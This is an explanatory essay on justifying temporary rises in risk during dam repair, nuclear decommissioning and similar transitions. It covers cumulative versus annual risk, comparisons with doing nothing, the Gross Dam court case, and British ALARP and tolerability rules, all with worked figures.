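# Justifying a temporary rise in risk during construction, repair and transitions

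## What a temporary rise in risk is and why it needs its own justification

A temporary rise in risk is a limited period in which the chance or scale of harm is higher than it was before work began, or than it will be once the work is over. Such periods occur in dam repair, the clearing of old nuclear sites, test flying and, arguably, the training of more capable AI models. Most numerical safety limits concern dangers that stay fairly steady from year to year, so people who want to accept a short, steep rise have to justify it separately.

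The Bureau of Reclamation, the US federal agency that runs many dams in the western states, gives a worked example in its guidance chapter *Construction Risks* (2019). An earth dam stands in an earthquake-prone area, a mile upstream of a major town, and the soil under its downstream side could turn liquid in an earthquake. To remove that soil, engineers must dig a trench down to bedrock at the foot of the dam, where the weight of the earth helps hold up the slope above. While the bottom of the trench is open, the slope is more likely to slide than it was before work began. Once the crew has refilled the trench with a mixture of soil and cement, the foundation is stronger than it was originally.

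### Hazard, rate, total and baseline

The usual British definitions of hazard and risk come from *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which explains how the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace safety regulator, makes decisions. A hazard is something's potential to cause harm because of what it is. A risk is the chance that the hazard will affect someone, or something of value, in a specified way. At the dam, the stored water is the hazard, and the risk is the chance that it escapes and drowns people in the town. Digging the trench changes the risk without adding water to the reservoir.

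HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) uses "risk" to cover both the chance of an event and its consequences, though people often use the word for the probability alone. The Bureau of Reclamation similarly reports, for each possible work schedule, both the probability that the dam fails and the average number of deaths to expect. An increase in either the probability or the consequences can therefore cause a temporary rise in risk. If several hundred workers camped in the flood path for a summer, the risk would go up even if the dam were no more likely to fail.

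An annual risk rate states how likely harm would be over a year if present conditions lasted that long. Cumulative risk is the total chance of harm over a stated period. The two relate roughly as speed relates to distance. When the numbers are small, the total is the rate multiplied by the time in years, added up over the phases of the job:

cumulative risk ≈ (rate 1 × time 1) + (rate 2 × time 2) + …

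(If S is that sum, the exact figure is 1 − e^(−S), which can never pass 100 per cent. At the levels common in dam safety the difference is negligible.)

The Bureau of Reclamation puts the dam's annual rate of failure from a sliding slope at about 1 in 50,000 while the trench is open in summer. Crews working two shifts a day from the start of July would need 2.8 months, which gives a total probability of failure of about 1 in 210,000. With one shift a day, the work would take 4.8 months and the total would be about 1 in 124,000. The slower schedule therefore exposes the town to about 70 per cent more risk over the whole job, even though the daily risk is practically the same.

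Baseline risk is the risk that would exist over the same period if nobody did the work. The unrepaired dam could also fail during those months, so the temporary rise is only the risk beyond what the town would have faced anyway. Baseline risk also changes over time, since a reservoir is more dangerous when it is full and a decaying building becomes more dangerous each year that its owner leaves it alone. Sometimes the risk is higher only in comparison with the risk after repair. For example, a plant in which inspectors have just found an old crack is no more dangerous than it was last week, but it is more dangerous than it would be after repair.

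*Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), uses "time at risk" for periods of heightened risk that an operator has to assess and justify. The term does not include routine variation in risk from starting up, shutting down or maintaining a plant, provided the operator understands the variation and has adequate safety measures in place.

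### Four situations

Temporary rises in risk come about in several ways, and the case for accepting one depends a good deal on how it arose.

Construction or repair work weakens or opens a structure in order to improve it. The Bureau of Reclamation's examples include trenches at the foot of a dam, excavations that lower the crest, digging that shortens the path along which water can seep through, and spillway replacement, which leaves the dam less able to pass a flood. The people downstream bear the danger and also stand to gain from a safer dam. Risks and benefits are less well matched when a dam is new, because, as HSE observed in 1988, building one puts the neighbours at risk while people further away share the benefits. If a crew stops halfway through a repair, the dam with its open trench is less safe than either the old dam or the finished one, and filling the trench in again only returns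 the dam to the condition that needed repair.

Removing an old hazard starts from a worse position, because the danger grows if the hazard is left alone. McFadden (2020), in *Regulation of UK Nuclear Legacy Facilities*, describes the silos at Sellafield in north-west England, which date from the early 1950s and hold a poorly recorded mixture of radioactive waste. Getting the waste out means cutting doors into the walls that contain it. Workers bear much of the immediate danger and the public bears some, while most of the benefit goes to people who will live near the site in later decades. If the work stops, the waste remains and the building keeps decaying.

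Continuing to operate until a defect is fixed involves no dangerous work at first, but workers and neighbours live with reduced safety margins while the operator keeps its income and customers keep their supply. In these cases, stopping often does restore most of the lost safety, which makes continuing harder to defend. There are exceptions, such as the Sellafield silos, which need a constant supply of argon gas to keep oxygen away from flammable waste and would not be made safe by switching it off.

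Moving from one system or stage to another temporarily raises risk because the new one is untested in actual use. Even after extensive simulation and wind-tunnel work, a test pilot still has to fly a new aircraft for the first time. Manufacturers keep that flight simple, with very few people on board and a route over thinly populated country, and make later flights more demanding. McFadden reports a similar step at Sellafield, where the operator could approve trials of new waste-retrieval equipment without radioactive material, but needed formal permission from ONR before trials with it. The makers and future users of a new system benefit from such a move, while test crews and people nearby bear the early risk. Stopping restores safety if the old system is still available and the step is reversible. An airline can keep flying its older aircraft, but a crew already in the air has to land the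 new one. AI developers make a comparable move when they train a more capable model or put it into use.

### What "cannot be reduced" can mean

Those who defend a temporary rise in risk usually say they cannot reduce it any further. This can mean three things, and each needs different evidence.

It may mean that further reduction is physically impossible. Digging out the foot of a slope always removes some of its support, and a strategic review at Sellafield concluded that no method of emptying the silos was free of risk. But "some risk is unavoidable" is a much weaker claim than "this much risk is unavoidable", and the two are easy to confuse. At the dam, pumps are meant to keep groundwater out of the trench, and the slope is far more stable while they run. The Bureau of Reclamation assumed a 10 per cent chance that the pumping system would fail, since nobody had designed it yet, and nearly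 all of the calculated danger came from that assumption. With perfectly reliable pumps, the estimate for work between March and June would drop from about 1 in 21,000 to about 1 in 3.3 million. No pump is perfectly reliable, but it would still have been badly wrong to call the first figure irreducible.

The phrase may also mean that the risk could be reduced further, but only with money, time and trouble grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. British safety law uses this sense. It requires the dutyholder (HSE's term for the person or organisation that creates a risk and must control it) to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Evidence for such a claim compares the money, time and trouble with the added safety.

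Or it may mean that a safer method exists but would take so long that the whole programme would become more dangerous. Normal good practice at Sellafield would be to retrieve the waste, stabilise it chemically, and then store it. Since nobody knew exactly what the silos contained, designing a treatment plant would have taken years, while the silos continued to decay. The operator, Sellafield Ltd, chose instead to put untreated waste into steel boxes in a modern store and treat it later. Similarly, when large steel plates blocked access to the waste, it cut them with water jets rather than wait a long time for a better tool, even though water can react with the waste to produce hydrogen. According to McFadden, a rise in risk is acceptable on these grounds only if the operator shows that it cannot be reduced further without harming the wider effort to reduce risk.

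This argument from delay is probably the most important of the three for old hazards and the easiest to abuse, since any project that is behind schedule can use it. It works only if the baseline risk is rising. If the hazard is not deteriorating, delay costs money and causes inconvenience, and the argument becomes one about disproportionate cost. The argument also depends heavily on the forecast of decay. McFadden, who wrote from within ONR and favours its approach, concedes that the structural decline of the silos is difficult to quantify.

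### The tolerability framework

Some risks are too high even when nobody can reduce them, and Britain has numerical guidelines for the limit. Sir Frank Layfield, who conducted the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. The resulting framework has three regions. In the unacceptable region, an activity should not normally go ahead, whatever its benefits. In the tolerable region, people live with a risk to gain some benefit, trusting that someone is controlling it properly and will reduce it further where practicable. In the broadly acceptable region, the risk is so low that regulators do not usually press for further reductions. HSE deliberately used "tolerable" as a weaker word than "acceptable", which it reserved for risks that people are prepared to take pretty much as they are.

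For workers, the unacceptable region begins at a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000. HSE based this figure on the risks that people in dangerous jobs already tolerated. Coalface workers, roofers and offshore oil workers ran risks of about that size, and only fishermen and some small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers exceeded it. For members of the public, the boundary is 1 in 10,000, which was about the average yearly chance of dying in a traffic accident. The broadly acceptable region begins at 1 in a million a year for both groups, roughly the chance of electrocution at home. HSE judged that a risk of this size does not change how people behave, provided they get some benefit from it and proper precautions are in place.

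One objection to this reasoning is that it treats what people endured as a guide to what they ought to endure, and a miner in the 1980s may not have had much choice. The figures have lasted nonetheless. HSE says on its website that the framework is unchanged and that it still relies on it, but that the framework is not guidance for dutyholders. HSE (2025) was moving the text to web pages and did not intend to change the principles.

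The boundaries also matter less in practice than their prominence suggests. They have no legal force of their own, and ONR's guidance on ALARP treats the duty to reduce risk as separate from tolerability, so a dutyholder may do everything reasonably practicable and still have an unacceptable risk. HSE wrote that the upper limits "rarely bite", partly because most industries keep risks well below them and partly because public concern about large accidents tends to decide the matter first. For such accidents, it also proposed that a single event that kills 50 people or more is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. It warned that this figure may not be valid for floods from a burst dam, which is the kind of accident in the Bureau of Reclamation's example, where a breach kills 900 people.

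### Yearly limits and dangers that last weeks

HSE set its limit for workers, 1 in 1,000 a year, for risks that a substantial group would bear "for any large part of a working life". Over forty years at that limit, a worker's chance of death would reach almost 4 per cent. Two weeks at ten times the limit add about 1 in 2,600, which is less than a single year at the limit adds. The rate during those two weeks is far inside the unacceptable region, even though they add only a small part of the total risk that the framework would just allow over a career.

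Whether a temporary risk to neighbours exceeds the public limit can depend on how it is measured. Suppose that a two-week job carries a 1 in 50,000 chance of killing a particular person who lives next to the site. Annualised, that is a rate of about 1 in 1,900, roughly five times the public limit of 1 in 10,000. Counted as the job's contribution to one calendar year's risk, it is a fifth of the limit. The limit itself does not determine which calculation is right. ONR's draft allows annualised risk to exceed yearly levels for a limited time, subject to conditions.

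Counting only the total makes almost any danger look small if it is brief enough. Six such jobs in one year would take the neighbour past the limit on either calculation, though each might have looked harmless to its planners on its own. A short job also still needs ordinary precautions. In HSE's example, if good practice calls for a guard on a machine with moving parts, the guard has to be there however briefly anyone uses the machine.

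A yearly limit also does not account for the alternative. The same limit would apply to a dam that was sound before the digging started and to one that was close to failure. Anyone who proposes to raise a risk for a time therefore has to say what they are comparing it with, and whether they or anyone else could do more to reduce it. They also have to say how high it will go and for how long, which is why the Bureau of Reclamation looks at the highest rate and its duration as well as the total. Someone then has to accept the risk, and in the Bureau's view the designer alone should not judge how much extra danger is acceptable, how long it may last, or how much to spend on reducing it.

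## Comparing the temporary rise with the risk of doing nothing

People who want to raise a risk for a time usually argue that the danger would be greater in the long run if nobody did the work. Checking that claim means adding up the risk over the same number of years with the work and without it. Let b be the yearly chance of failure as things stand (the baseline rate), c the yearly rate during the work, a the yearly rate afterwards, d the length of the work in years, and T the number of years in the comparison. When the chances are small,

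risk of doing nothing ≈ b × T

risk of acting ≈ c × d + a × (T − d)

Suppose a dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any year. Repairing it would take six months and raise the rate to 4 in 10,000 a year during the work, then lower it to 1 in 100,000 a year afterwards. Over 20 years, the risk without the repair adds up to 0.0001 × 20 = 0.002, or 1 in 500. With the repair, it adds up to 0.0004 × 0.5 + 0.00001 × 19.5, which is about 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500. The repair removes about four-fifths of the 20-year risk, and about half of the remaining risk falls within the six months of work.

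During those six months, people downstream face 0.00015 more risk than they would without the repair. In each later year they face 0.00009 less. The reduction therefore offsets the extra risk about 1.7 years after completion, or 2.2 years after the start. An owner who planned to drain the reservoir permanently next year would have no safety reason to repair the dam first.

### How long the work may take

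Setting the two totals equal gives the longest the work could last before acting became the worse choice:

d = T × (b − a) ÷ (c − a)

With the figures above, the test permits a repair of about 4.6 years, which is far too generous for a six-month job. A repair that took four and a half years would still pass, with a total just under 0.0020, although the people downstream would have borne about five times the risk of a repair that finished on time. The test compares a slow repair with no repair, when the owner could usually have had a quicker one. The permitted time also grows with the horizon. For the same dam, it doubles to 9.2 years if the horizon is 40 years.

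The break-even point also doesn't help a manager whose project is running late. Cancelling the work after 4.6 years would not restore the old rate of 1 in 10,000, because the dam would still be open. It makes more sense to compare each delay with finishing promptly. Every extra month at the higher rate adds about 0.00003, or 1 in 31,000, to the risk, and a manager can weigh that against the price of a second shift or a spare pump.

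### The trench at the foot of the dam

The Bureau of Reclamation makes this kind of comparison between work schedules in its example of the trench at the foot of an earth dam. It uses an event tree, a diagram that breaks a possible accident into successive events and gives each one a probability, assuming that the earlier ones have happened. The four steps in the tree for the trench are which range of heights the reservoir is in, whether the pumps that drain the trench work, whether the slope above slides, and whether what is left of the dam holds back the water. The last step matters because the most likely slides would leave part of the dam standing on the reservoir side.

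Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance of that accident. The Bureau estimates a 1.2 per cent chance that the reservoir is above its normal maximum between March and June. It assumes a 10 per cent chance that the pumps fail, a 2.1 per cent chance that the slope then slides, and a 94.5 per cent chance that the remnant gives way. The product is about 24 in a million. Levels up to 20 feet below the normal maximum are about thirty times as likely but much less dangerous, and contribute 22 in a million. The other branches together add less than 1 in a million. So about half of the springtime risk comes from levels above the normal maximum, which the reservoir seldom reaches.

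The branches add up to a rate of 46.6 in a million for March to June, when spring runoff fills the reservoir. The rate falls to 20.2 in a million for July to October, when farmers and towns draw the water down, and to 19.9 in a million for November to February, when the operator must keep the level low to leave room for floods. The Bureau finds the risk of a schedule by multiplying the months of work in each season by that season's rate, adding the results and dividing by 12.

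| Schedule | Months of work | Calculation (rates per million) | Chance of failure during the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two shifts from 1 July | 2.8 | 2.8 × 20.2 ÷ 12 | 4.7 in a million |
| Two shifts from 1 November | 3.4 | 3.4 × 19.9 ÷ 12 | 5.6 in a million |
| One shift from 1 July | 4.8 | (4 × 20.2 + 0.8 × 19.9) ÷ 12 | 8.1 in a million |
| One shift from 1 November | 5.8 | (4 × 19.9 + 1.8 × 46.6) ÷ 12 | 13.6 in a million |

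Starting in November with one shift is about three times as risky as starting in July with two, even though winter has the lowest rate of the three seasons. The winter job takes about twice as long because rain stops work on more days and a single crew works more slowly. It also runs 1.8 months into the spring, while the reservoir is filling, and those weeks account for half of its total risk. Adding a second shift would finish the winter job before March and bring its risk close to that of the summer schedules. The Bureau concluded that one shift from November would create a risk high enough to warrant urgent action at an existing dam, while two shifts from July would keep the risk within the dam's existing range. It recommended requiring summer work.

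The Bureau calls the seasonal figures four-month probabilities, but dividing them by 12 is correct only if they are yearly rates. If they are four-month probabilities, the divisor should be 4 and every total in the table should be three times as large. The ranking of the schedules would stay the same, but they would compare less favorably with the dam's existing risk.

Making the pumps more reliable would reduce the risk far more than improving the schedule. While the pumps run, the chance of a slide is 2.4 in a million whatever the height of the reservoir, because any large slide would have to pass through ground that the pumps have dried out. If they fail, the chance ranges from 20 in a million with the reservoir low to 4 per cent at its highest recorded level. With perfectly reliable pumps, even one shift from November would carry a risk of only about 1 in 8 million. Reducing the chance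 of pump failure from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would cut the risk roughly ninefold. These figures cover only the risk of a slide, and the Bureau wants planners to estimate the risks from seepage and earthquakes in the same way.

### The ratio of construction risk to baseline risk

To show how large an increase people are accepting, the Bureau divides the risk during construction by the baseline risk over the same period:

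ratio = sum of (rate in each phase × length of that phase) ÷ (baseline rate × length of the whole job)

The Bureau does not calculate this ratio for the trench. In the 20-year example it is 4, since the dam is four times as likely to fail during the repair as it would have been over the same period without the repair. The ratio would still be 4 if the repair took a week or ten years at the same failure rate, because the repair's length cancels out.

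Training slides by the Bureau of Reclamation show how much duration matters when choosing how to dig out a dam's foundation. An open excavation takes 8 months, costs $36–43 million and has a risk figure of 5 to 16 during construction. Digging in small separate cells takes 23 to 42 months, costs about $70 million and has a figure of 1 to 4. Not building at all has a figure of 1.0, so these are apparently multiples of the baseline risk. If each multiple applied for the whole job, the open excavation would add as much risk as leaving the dam unrepaired for 32 to 120 months. The cellular method would add the equivalent of 0 to 126 months. At the upper end, the cellular method is no safer overall, because its risk figure is a quarter as high but it takes about five times as long. However, the Bureau rates its chance of delay as low and that of the open excavation as high.

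### Decay and the value of waiting

All these calculations depend on the risk if the work did not go ahead, which is seldom as steady as in the 20-year example. If the unrepaired dam's yearly chance of failure rose by 1 in 100,000 each year, the total risk from doing nothing for 20 years would be 0.0040, twice the earlier figure. For a decaying structure, such as the silos at Sellafield, using today's failure rate understates the case for acting, by an amount that depends on the forecast of decay.

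It is usually also possible to act later. Suppose engineers expect a new technique that would halve the risk during the repair, from 4 to 2 in 10,000 a year. Waiting for it would reduce the construction risk by 0.0001, but each year of waiting would add 0.00009, because people would be living below the old dam instead of the repaired one. On those figures, waiting is worthwhile only if the technique arrives within about 13 months. Even a technique that added no risk to the baseline would justify waiting only 1.7 years.

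Waiting therefore adds risk even if the structure is not deteriorating, provided that the work would leave it safer than it is now. Deterioration increases that risk, but only slightly over a short wait. At the rate just described, it shortens the 13 months by less than one. The owner can also reduce the risk of waiting, for example by keeping the reservoir lower until the work starts. If that halved the baseline rate, it would be worth waiting two and a half years for the better technique.

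New information can also be worth waiting for. Further drilling may reveal that the foundation is sounder than engineers feared, or a court may rule on a disputed permit. An owner who waits can still start later, but once the trench is dug, restoring the dam takes more work and adds more risk. The value of waiting is roughly the chance that the news will change the decision, multiplied by the harm avoided as a result. That value must be weighed against the extra baseline risk during the wait. If no plausible finding would change the plan, waiting for information only prolongs the danger.

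### Work already half done

If the crew in the 20-year example abandoned the repair after three months and nobody ever closed the excavation, the risk would stay at 4 in 10,000 a year and the total would reach 0.0080, four times the risk of doing nothing. A planner who thought that outcome more than about 21 per cent likely should not begin, even though a repair that went to plan would carry only a fifth of the risk of doing nothing.

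In 2025 a Colorado court had to decide whether to halt work on an unfinished dam. Denver Water, a utility that serves about 1.5 million people, began raising Gross Dam in April 2022 to store more water. Six environmental groups had sued over a US Army Corps of Engineers permit that allowed the utility to place fill material in wetlands. According to the Climate Litigation Database's entry on *Save the Colorado v. Semonite*, a district court had dismissed the suit in 2021 for lack of jurisdiction, and an appeal court revived it in September 2022, five months after construction began. In October 2024 Judge Christine Arguello ruled that the permit was unlawful, partly because the Corps had not shown that less damaging alternatives were impracticable. In April 2025 she cancelled the permit, barred Denver Water from enlarging the reservoir and ordered a temporary halt to work on the dam. The appeal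 court lifted the halt while she heard from engineers about what would make the structure safe.

By the hearing in May, the dam stood at 280 feet, about 60 per cent of its planned height. Denver Water had removed the old spillway, which carries floodwater past a dam, and the stilling basin, which absorbs the force of that water at the bottom. It had also cut the slopes on either side back to bare rock. Michael Rogers, the engineer responsible for the design, testified that he had planned for continuous work, with no pause longer than four weeks. Designing a smaller dam would take at least 18 months and probably two years or more, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which supervises the dam's safety, would have to approve the new design.

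The engineers disagreed about how dangerous that wait would be. Rogers said that the risk of catastrophic failure increased every day. Stephen Rigbey, the expert for the environmental groups, thought the danger to people downstream was negligible for the next couple of years, and no greater than the risk Denver Water had already accepted during construction. He suggested lowering the reservoir further or fitting flashboards, which are temporary boards along the top of a dam. Denver Water's project manager replied that when flashboards fail they release "an instant wall of water". Frank Blackett, FERC's regional engineer, said that a longer delay would make a severe storm more likely to arrive before the dam was ready.

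Part of this disagreement comes from confusing the yearly risk with the total risk. Rigbey could be right that the yearly risk in 2026 would be no higher than in 2024, and Blackett would still be right that two more years without a spillway add to the chance of disaster. The builders had accepted the danger on the understanding that it would last about five years. If the yearly risk stayed the same, a two-year pause would add 40 per cent to the total risk they had accepted, and the rest of the construction would still have to be done.

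The *Order on Permanent Injunction Regarding Dam Construction*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado on 29 May 2025, allowed Denver Water to finish the dam. Judge Arguello found no evidence that completing it would do further environmental damage, while a long halt could lead to deaths. She wrote that the court "will not gamble with human life, no matter the odds". That would be impossible to follow as a general rule, because continuing to build also carries some risk. Her order gives no numerical estimate of the chance of failure for either finishing or halting. Her conclusion is easier to defend as a comparison, because finishing was the fastest way to end the risk from an unfinished dam and nobody had offered a quick way to make the unfinished dam permanently safe.

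She also separated the work that removed the danger from the work that only delivered the benefit. Denver Water could build the new spillway and stilling basin, but it could not fill the larger reservoir. *Federal judge permits completion of Denver Water dam work, citing safety concerns*, published by Colorado Politics, reports that she had observed earlier that most of the 500,000 trees around the reservoir were still alive, so a court could still protect them. This is a sensible way to handle a half-finished project, because the danger justifies whatever work is needed to end it, while the rest of the plan has to be justified separately.

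On 15 September 2026 the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the region, reversed Judge Arguello's ruling on the permit, lifted the ban on enlarging the reservoir and told the lower court to enter judgment against the environmental groups. It found that the Corps had reasonably defined the project's purpose, compared the costs of the alternatives and considered climate change. Denver Water may now fill the reservoir, as KUNC reported in *Denver Water can finish and fill Gross Reservoir, US appeals court rules* (2026). Because the appeal court upheld the permit, it did not have to decide how much weight to give the fact that a dam is half-built when its permit is unlawful.

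Anyone who starts building quickly can create the danger that later justifies finishing. In April 2025 Judge Arguello said that she would not reward Denver Water for building despite serious legal challenges. The appeal judges were more sympathetic to the utility. *10th Circuit weighs Gross Reservoir expansion, judge's 'punishment' of Denver Water* (Colorado Politics, 2026) reports that at their July 2026 hearing, Judge Nancy Moritz pointed out that nothing had stopped Denver Water from going ahead. The dam was complete by then, and she asked how the Corps could evaluate alternatives when "there's only one". Several cities and water authorities had warned the court that, under Judge Arguello's approach, builders would have to stop as soon as anyone sued, however weak the claim.

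Both sides have a point, but they are answering different questions. A comparison that starts from the half-built dam can settle what to do next, but not whether Denver Water should have begun in 2022, when the old dam was still intact and the purpose was to store more water rather than to repair a defect. Judge Arguello acknowledged this problem in a footnote, citing an older opinion by Stephen Breyer, then an appeal judge, about people's reluctance to tear down projects once they have built them. Owners should count the danger of a forced stop before work starts, when they can still wait for a ruling or divide the job into stages that are each safe to stop at.

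Owners can also prepare for an emergency during the work. The Association of State Dam Safety Officials published an account of an earthquake retrofit in which engineers had to cut away much of a dam's downstream slope while the reservoir was nearly full. They first repaired and upgraded the outlet works, which did not strengthen the slope but would let operators lower the water if something went wrong while the dam was weakened.

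### Where the comparison falls short

The estimates are often weak, especially for the construction period. Engineers can judge an old dam by decades of behaviour, but the open trench will exist only once, for a few months. In the trench example, the Bureau of Reclamation put the chance of a slide with failed pumps and very high water between 0.2 and 4 per cent, and used the average. The *Preface* to its risk manual warns that such methods of estimating risk do not give accurate or precise numbers. The Bureau's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) add that an estimate above a guideline value is not enough on its own to justify action.

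*Reclamation's Approach to Construction Risk Analysis and Risk Assessment* (2023) reports that the Bureau no longer uses quantitative risk analysis for temporary risks and prefers to identify the main threats and deal with them. The 2019 chapter with the trench example nevertheless remains on the agency's *Risk Management* web page. The example offers some support for the change, because its most useful result was that nearly all the danger came from the pumps, which an experienced engineer might have guessed. But it would have been harder to guess that the season with the lowest rate could produce the riskiest schedule.

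Rough numbers are still enough to make a choice when the gap is wide. In the 20-year example, the rate during the repair would have to be nine times the estimate before doing nothing became safer. Planners are more likely to go wrong by leaving something out. *Dam and Levee Safety Risk during Remedial Construction* (Schaefer, 2022) lists blocked bypass tunnels and damage from grouting (injecting cement into the ground) among the ways repairs have made dams more dangerous. It also singles out cofferdams, the temporary dams that keep water away from a work site. A plan that includes the benefit of a cofferdam also has to include the chance that it fails.

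Adding up risk over the years also hides who bears the danger and who gets the benefit. In the 20-year example, a family that moves away two years after the repair begins has faced more danger than if nobody had touched the dam, while a family that arrives the following year gets only the benefit. At Gross Dam, a failure could flood parts of Boulder and Greeley, but the extra water is for Denver Water's customers. The 2023 paper on the Bureau's approach draws a related distinction between the risks of an old dam, inherited from earlier generations, and those an agency chooses to create when it alters one. People who think this difference matters may favour a rule against any increase over a rule that counts only the total.

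Finally, the sum treats an early death and a later reduction in risk as if they could cancel out. The extra risk is offset after 1.7 years only on average. If the dam fails in the third month, the people it kills gain nothing from later safety, and the expected safer years may never come. Some losses are also close to certain from the start. Judge Arguello found that tearing down the old Gross Dam had already caused environmental injury, and under the law she applied, money can seldom make good such harm. Anyone who weighs lost wetlands or forest against a small chance of a deadly flood has to decide how much each matters, which cannot be worked out by adding up probabilities.

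## Showing that the risk cannot reasonably be reduced further

A job can be safer than doing nothing and still be more dangerous than it needs to be. For example, digging a trench at the foot of a town's dam might leave the town better off over twenty years, even if the builders left out a spare pump to save money. In Britain, the ALARP duty to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable" is meant to prevent this kind of unnecessary risk.

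### The legal test

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949 after a collapse in an underground roadway killed a miner. The court weighed the amount of risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An employer may leave out a precaution only by showing a gross disproportion between the two, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". If the sacrifice equals the risk or only somewhat outweighs it, the employer has to take the precaution.

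The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 imposes the same duty in the words "so far as is reasonably practicable", and protects the public as well as employees. ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) still relies on the 1949 wording. The courts have not ruled authoritatively on how large a disproportion must be to count as gross.

ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a guide for its inspectors, summarises the duty in two questions: what more could the operator do to reduce the risk, and why is it not doing it? An operator does not answer either question by only describing the precautions it already takes.

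### Good practice and the search for options

For familiar dangers, other people have usually answered both questions already. Regulators use the term "relevant good practice" for controls that normally make a risk ALARP in similar circumstances, such as an established design code or an inspection schedule. The practice must suit the job and be good enough to satisfy the law, but it need not be the best anyone has achieved. Approved codes of practice carry the most weight in court, followed by regulators' guidance, other written standards and then unwritten industry custom. An operator may depart from good practice, but ONR does not usually accept less protection as a result.

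Good practice is less helpful for jobs that temporarily raise risk, because many of them happen only once. No standard explains, for example, how to cut into a seventy-year-old silo full of poorly recorded waste. In such cases ONR treats good practice as a starting point and expects the operator to search the options more fully. For an old building, the operator compares what the building has with what a new one would need, then works out which gaps it can reasonably close.

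The search should begin with the safest option, so that engineers have to justify each step down in safety rather than each improvement on the cheapest design. They should first try to remove a hazard, for example by switching to a hydraulic fluid that does not burn, then to reduce the amount of it, and only then to control it. Among controls, ONR prefers robust equipment to rules that people must remember to follow, and measures that protect everyone to those that protect one person at a time.

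ONR expects an operator that rejects the safest option to consider partial versions, combinations, and how long each would take to put in place, rather than go straight to the cheapest. Suppose that a simple measure could remove 60 per cent of a risk after one month, and a better one could remove 95 per cent after three years. Over five years, the simple measure would leave people exposed to as much risk as 2.05 years at the original rate, and the better one to as much as 3.1 years. The better measure would lead to less total risk only if the danger lasted more than eight years. Installing the simple measure now and the better one when it is ready would reduce the five-year figure to 1.35 years.

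### Gross disproportion in figures

Operators can settle most cases with good practice and engineering judgement. Where they do use figures, they can reject a measure on grounds of cost only if

cost of the measure > disproportion factor × value of the harm avoided

At the Sizewell B inquiry, John Locke, a former director general of HSE, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested about 2 where the risk is low and about 10 where it is higher. ONR starts from 10 for high risks, but has no formula and decides case by case.

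The trench at the foot of the dam can serve as an example, treated as if British rules applied to it. With one shift from 1 November, the chance of failure during the job was 13.6 in a million. Cutting the chance of pump failure from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would lower that by 12.1 in a million, to about 1.5. A breach would kill 900 people, so better pumps would prevent about 0.011 deaths on average. Assuming that preventing one death is worth £2 million, the benefit is about £22,000. The same method gives the value of adding a second shift.

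| Measure | Risk removed, per million | Value of deaths avoided | Spending required, factor of 2 | Spending required, factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better pumps | 12.1 | £22,000 | up to £44,000 | up to £220,000 |
| Second shift, existing pumps | 8.0 | £14,000 | up to £29,000 | up to £144,000 |
| Second shift, better pumps | 0.9 | £1,600 | up to £3,200 | up to £16,000 |

A pumping system that cost £100,000 would be compulsory with a factor of 10 and optional with a factor of 2. One could argue for either factor, because the risk to each resident is well below the public limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, but a single accident would kill 900 people.

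The last row shows why operators have to assess measures together. A second shift is worth nine times as much with unreliable pumps as with reliable ones, so an operator who assessed the two measures separately might pay for both when one would be enough, or reject one because of another that is never put in place.

Even the largest sum looks small for a danger to 900 people, because the chance of failure is so low. ONR lets operators add cleanup costs and other off-site losses. If the flood also did £1 billion of damage, better pumps would be worth about £34,000, and the most the builder could be required to spend would rise to about £340,000.

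The inputs can matter more than the factor. If the true chance of pump failure were 2 per cent instead of the assumed 10, a second shift would be worth about a fifth as much. Engineers often choose pessimistic figures to be safe, but pessimism about one danger can distort a comparison with another. ONR recommends that operators use best estimates when weighing short-term against long-term risk, and check how the answer changes if those estimates are wrong.

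### Arguments that ONR rejects

An operator cannot justify leaving out a precaution by saying that it has no money. ONR applies the same standard to every dutyholder, whatever its size or resources. It does accept that trying to make too many improvements at once can be unsafe, and that operators have to put work in some order. An operator may therefore be able to delay a measure until spring, for example, to complete a more urgent repair first, provided it can defend the timing as carefully as the measure.

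A cost-benefit calculation is not enough on its own either. It can support an engineering argument, but ONR does not let operators use one to justify an intolerable risk or poor engineering, or to reject good practice without an alternative that is at least as good. If builders of deep excavations normally keep a standby pump, a contractor could not leave it out just because its value in the table above is only £22,000. Operators must also count costs honestly. Profit lost during a shutdown counts, but if the plant was going to shut anyway, only the profit lost on the extra days does.

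ONR is similarly wary of discounting, which gives future costs less weight than present ones, and typically rejects it as a reason to delay decommissioning. At a discount rate of 3.5 per cent a year, a £100 million clean-up thirty years away is valued at about £36 million today, so delay nearly always looks like a saving.

The balance also excludes risks and costs outside the dutyholder's undertaking, meaning the activities that the dutyholder controls or influences. One site cannot reject a precaution because of the expense to a neighbouring company. An operator also cannot count the country's need for electricity. ONR may consider some wider effects, such as a delay at one site making another site more dangerous, when it later decides whether to grant permission. In 2024 it said that it lacked the authority and knowledge to judge national interests such as "keeping the lights on".

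Keeping a project's benefits separate from its ALARP case stops a popular project from being held to a weaker safety duty. It also means an ALARP case may leave out the main reason for doing the work. The ALARP case for a new dam would cover how safely the builders can work, while the town's need for water would be considered in a different decision.

### Why an ALARP risk can still be unacceptable

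A risk can be ALARP and still be intolerable, because ALARP depends on what the next precaution would achieve, while tolerability depends on how much danger remains. Suppose that twenty workers each face a 1 in 500 chance of death a year, twice the limit for workers. The only precaution left would cost £50 million and reduce the chance to 1 in 550. Over ten years it would avoid about 0.036 deaths, worth some £73,000 at £2 million each. The cost is grossly disproportionate to that benefit, so the employer has met its duty even though the danger to the workers is still unacceptable.

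A risk far below the level that concerns regulators can also fail to be ALARP. If those workers faced a risk of 1 in 2 million a year and a £10 sign would halve it, the risk would not be ALARP until someone put up the sign.

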